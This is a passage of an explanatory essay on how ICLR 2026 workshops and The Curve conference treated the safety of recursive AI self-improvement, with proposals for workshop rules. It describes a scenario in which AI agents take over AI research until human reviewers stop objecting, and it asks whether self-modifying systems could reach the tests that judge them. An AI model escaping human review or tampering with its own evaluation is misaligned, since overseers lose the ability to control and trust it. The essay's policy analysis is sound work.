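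Neither document binds anyone who didn't sign it, and signatories face no penalty for ignoring what they signed. ICLR can turn down workshop proposals, so it could give the principles some force by including them in its guidance for workshops. It would then have to define what the principles leave open, and researchers still disagree about that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports "no consensus" on which signs of RSI should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. The institute, a think tank, plans to develop thresholds with AI developers, evaluators and government safety bodies, but its plan doesn't mention conferences.

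ICLR can influence what academics study and what companies publish, but it has no control over research that a lab keeps to itself. The most capable self-improving systems may never appear in a conference paper. Students can still learn from a conference which tests a self-improvement paper should include, and carry those habits into the companies they join.

### The other workshops on the same day

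A year earlier, ICLR hosted a related workshop with a more alarming title. The organizers, Setlur, Kang and colleagues, present self-improvement in *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision* as a solution to a shortage of data. Models need more text than people produce, so they might learn from data that models generate. This may help explain why safety had a small place in the 2026 plans. Many researchers came to self-improvement through a practical problem in training, and they don't see their work as a step towards the intelligence explosion Good described.

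But the organizers of another workshop at ICLR 2026 in Rio, "Lifelong Agents", gave safety a larger place. Like the RSI workshop, it covered agents that improve over time. According to the description on ICLR's site, its organizers combined continual learning and self-improvement with "long-term alignment with human values", and they put the word "aligning" in the subtitle. This shows that people working on a closely related topic at the same conference didn't consider it too early to make safety part of the theme, though it doesn't show how many of the workshop's papers were about alignment.

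The Post-AGI organizers went further still, asking whether AI could grow beyond human control and how people could oversee automated discovery. They gave priority to safety and robustness in their technical track, and invited papers on interpretability and on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. A separate track covered governance, including the risks on the way to superintelligence. Their task was easier in one respect, because they asked people to imagine a future technology. The RSI organizers asked for working systems, and researchers who submit papers on those usually want to show that their scores improved.

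ICLR also had a workshop mainly about safety, "Agents in the Wild", whose organizers called it the first dedicated venue for the safety and security of AI agents in real-world use. They were concerned that agents act on their own and make decisions people can't reverse. In a sense, ICLR had accepted the separability argument, because it gave builders of self-improving agents and specialists in agent safety separate workshops.

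All of these workshops ran from nine to five on 26 April, so anyone who wanted to attend both the RSI workshop and Agents in the Wild had to miss part of each. Safety specialists may have sent their papers to the safety workshop instead, which would help explain the low count at the RSI workshop. The overlap was probably accidental, since ICLR had to fit dozens of events into two workshop days. But the separability argument depends on specialists and builders exchanging results, which the overlap made harder.

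The "AI for Peace" workshop addressed researchers' responsibilities most directly. Its organizers worried that armed forces adapt machine learning research to military uses, possibly without the researchers' knowledge or consent. They planned to discuss how to do research with ethics and international law at its core. The RSI organizers could have spent an hour on a similar discussion without turning their event into a safety workshop.

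### The Curve

At the autumn 2026 meeting of The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley run by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, one panel discussed how to monitor and stop recursive self-improvement. The few hundred guests at the conference included AI researchers, lab executives, safety activists, politicians and journalists. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that the panel opened with a scenario in which AI agents gradually take over AI research during 2027, until human reviewers "stop saying no". Eli Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble*, found that most people he spoke with seemed to believe this timeline.

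One panelist called RSI "straightforwardly a bad idea" and proposed that labs be allowed to use a model for internal research only after it had been public for some months. Under a six-month rule, for example, a lab that released a model in March couldn't use it to build the next one until September, which would give outsiders time to find faults. This would address the complaint that outside researchers can't test the models labs use internally. But it would also give labs a reason to release a dangerous model early, to start the waiting period sooner.

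The panelist also wanted other researchers to stigmatize RSI, arguing that people who try to make AI research faster with less oversight "should feel bad" when they describe that aim. Academics told Field that colleagues already treat talk of an intelligence explosion as slightly crankish, so such stigma would shift the embarrassment from people who warn about RSI to people who build it.

Stigma can discourage research on recursive self-improvement without a law or an international agreement, because researchers care what their colleagues think. But it works badly when people don't agree on which work it applies to. Someone who studies agent memory could feel accused, while a company that automates its research could avoid the stigma by calling the work "productivity". Researchers could also avoid it by dropping the phrase "recursive self-improvement" from their paper titles.

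At The Curve, Silicon Valley congressman Ro Khanna called for a temporary ban on RSI, and Bengio urged panelists to support a ban and slow AI down. In a separate debate, one speaker wanted Congress to set the pace of AI development, while the other wanted to make companies liable for harm and require them to share the cost of insurance. Pariser doubted that insurance alone could work in time, because courts and insurers usually take many years to respond to a new risk.

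The guests at The Curve discussed what to do about RSI in far more depth than people in Rio did, judging by the published programme. But they were a selected group who came to talk about the future of AI, and organizers can more easily fill a panel on stopping RSI there than at a conference where people present their own methods. Elsewhere in the field, too, people who want to restrict the research often attend different events from many of the people who do it.

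### What organizers could require

The case for having no rule is that authors know their own work best. A compulsory section on safety would produce a lot of empty text, especially at a workshop as varied as this one. The accepted papers included one on turning polynomials into circuits and another on estimating depth in video, whose authors would have had little to report. Having no rule also leaves room for good research that nobody planned, such as *Contextual Drag*. But under this arrangement, the ICLR workshop produced only two papers clearly about the safety of self-improvement.

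Organizers could require a short safety section only when a system makes lasting changes to itself. Authors would answer a few factual questions:

- Did the score include anything other than performance on the task?
- Did the authors test for unsafe behaviour before and after the changes?
- Could they undo each change?
- Could the system reach the test that judged it?

Authors could truthfully answer "no" to all of these questions and still get their paper accepted. Readers would learn from the answers which systems nobody had tested, and the answers would be harder to copy from a template than a paragraph about the impact of AI on society. Answering would take little more work than the funding disclosure that the organizers already required. Requiring authors to run the tests would take more. If each paper needed one day of testing, 110 papers would need 110 working days, and a student who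 couldn't afford the testing might submit elsewhere. Authors lose very little by leaving a non-archival workshop, since they can post the same paper online.

Inviting a safety speaker is easier. One of five invited talks would reach most of the audience, whereas a visitor could easily walk past two of the 75 posters. The speaker could be a specialist who tests self-improving agents, or a critic who argues against building them. The specialist would help authors improve their experiments, while the critic would ask whether they should run them, a question that a list of technical lenses doesn't include. Neither talk would change papers that the organizers had already accepted, so an invitation works best alongside some requirement for the papers.

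A separate safety workshop lets specialists discuss their methods in detail, which a single session at a workshop for people who build agents would not. But if the two workshops run at the same time, the separate one is a poor substitute for covering safety at the builders' workshop. ICLR could schedule them on different days, or the organizers could hold a joint poster session. Either would cost much less than a new event, but would help only if builders chose to attend.

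ICLR could add a question to its proposal guidance about how organizers would address serious harm that might follow if research on their topic succeeds. This would cover the whole line of research, and organizers would have a reason to answer well because they compete for rooms. They seem to respond to what ICLR asks for. The conference wants diverse speakers and organizers, and P-AGI advertised a 50/50 gender balance among its own, although it might have done this anyway. Reviewers would need some knowledge of AI safety, or they would reward the most reassuring answers.

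A rule also has to identify the work it covers without relying on what authors call it. If ICLR required safety questions only for papers on "recursive self-improvement", an author could avoid them by submitting a paper on the same agent to the workshop in room 101 C instead of the one in room 101 D. If the questions applied to any system that tests and keeps changes to itself, they would cover papers at both workshops.
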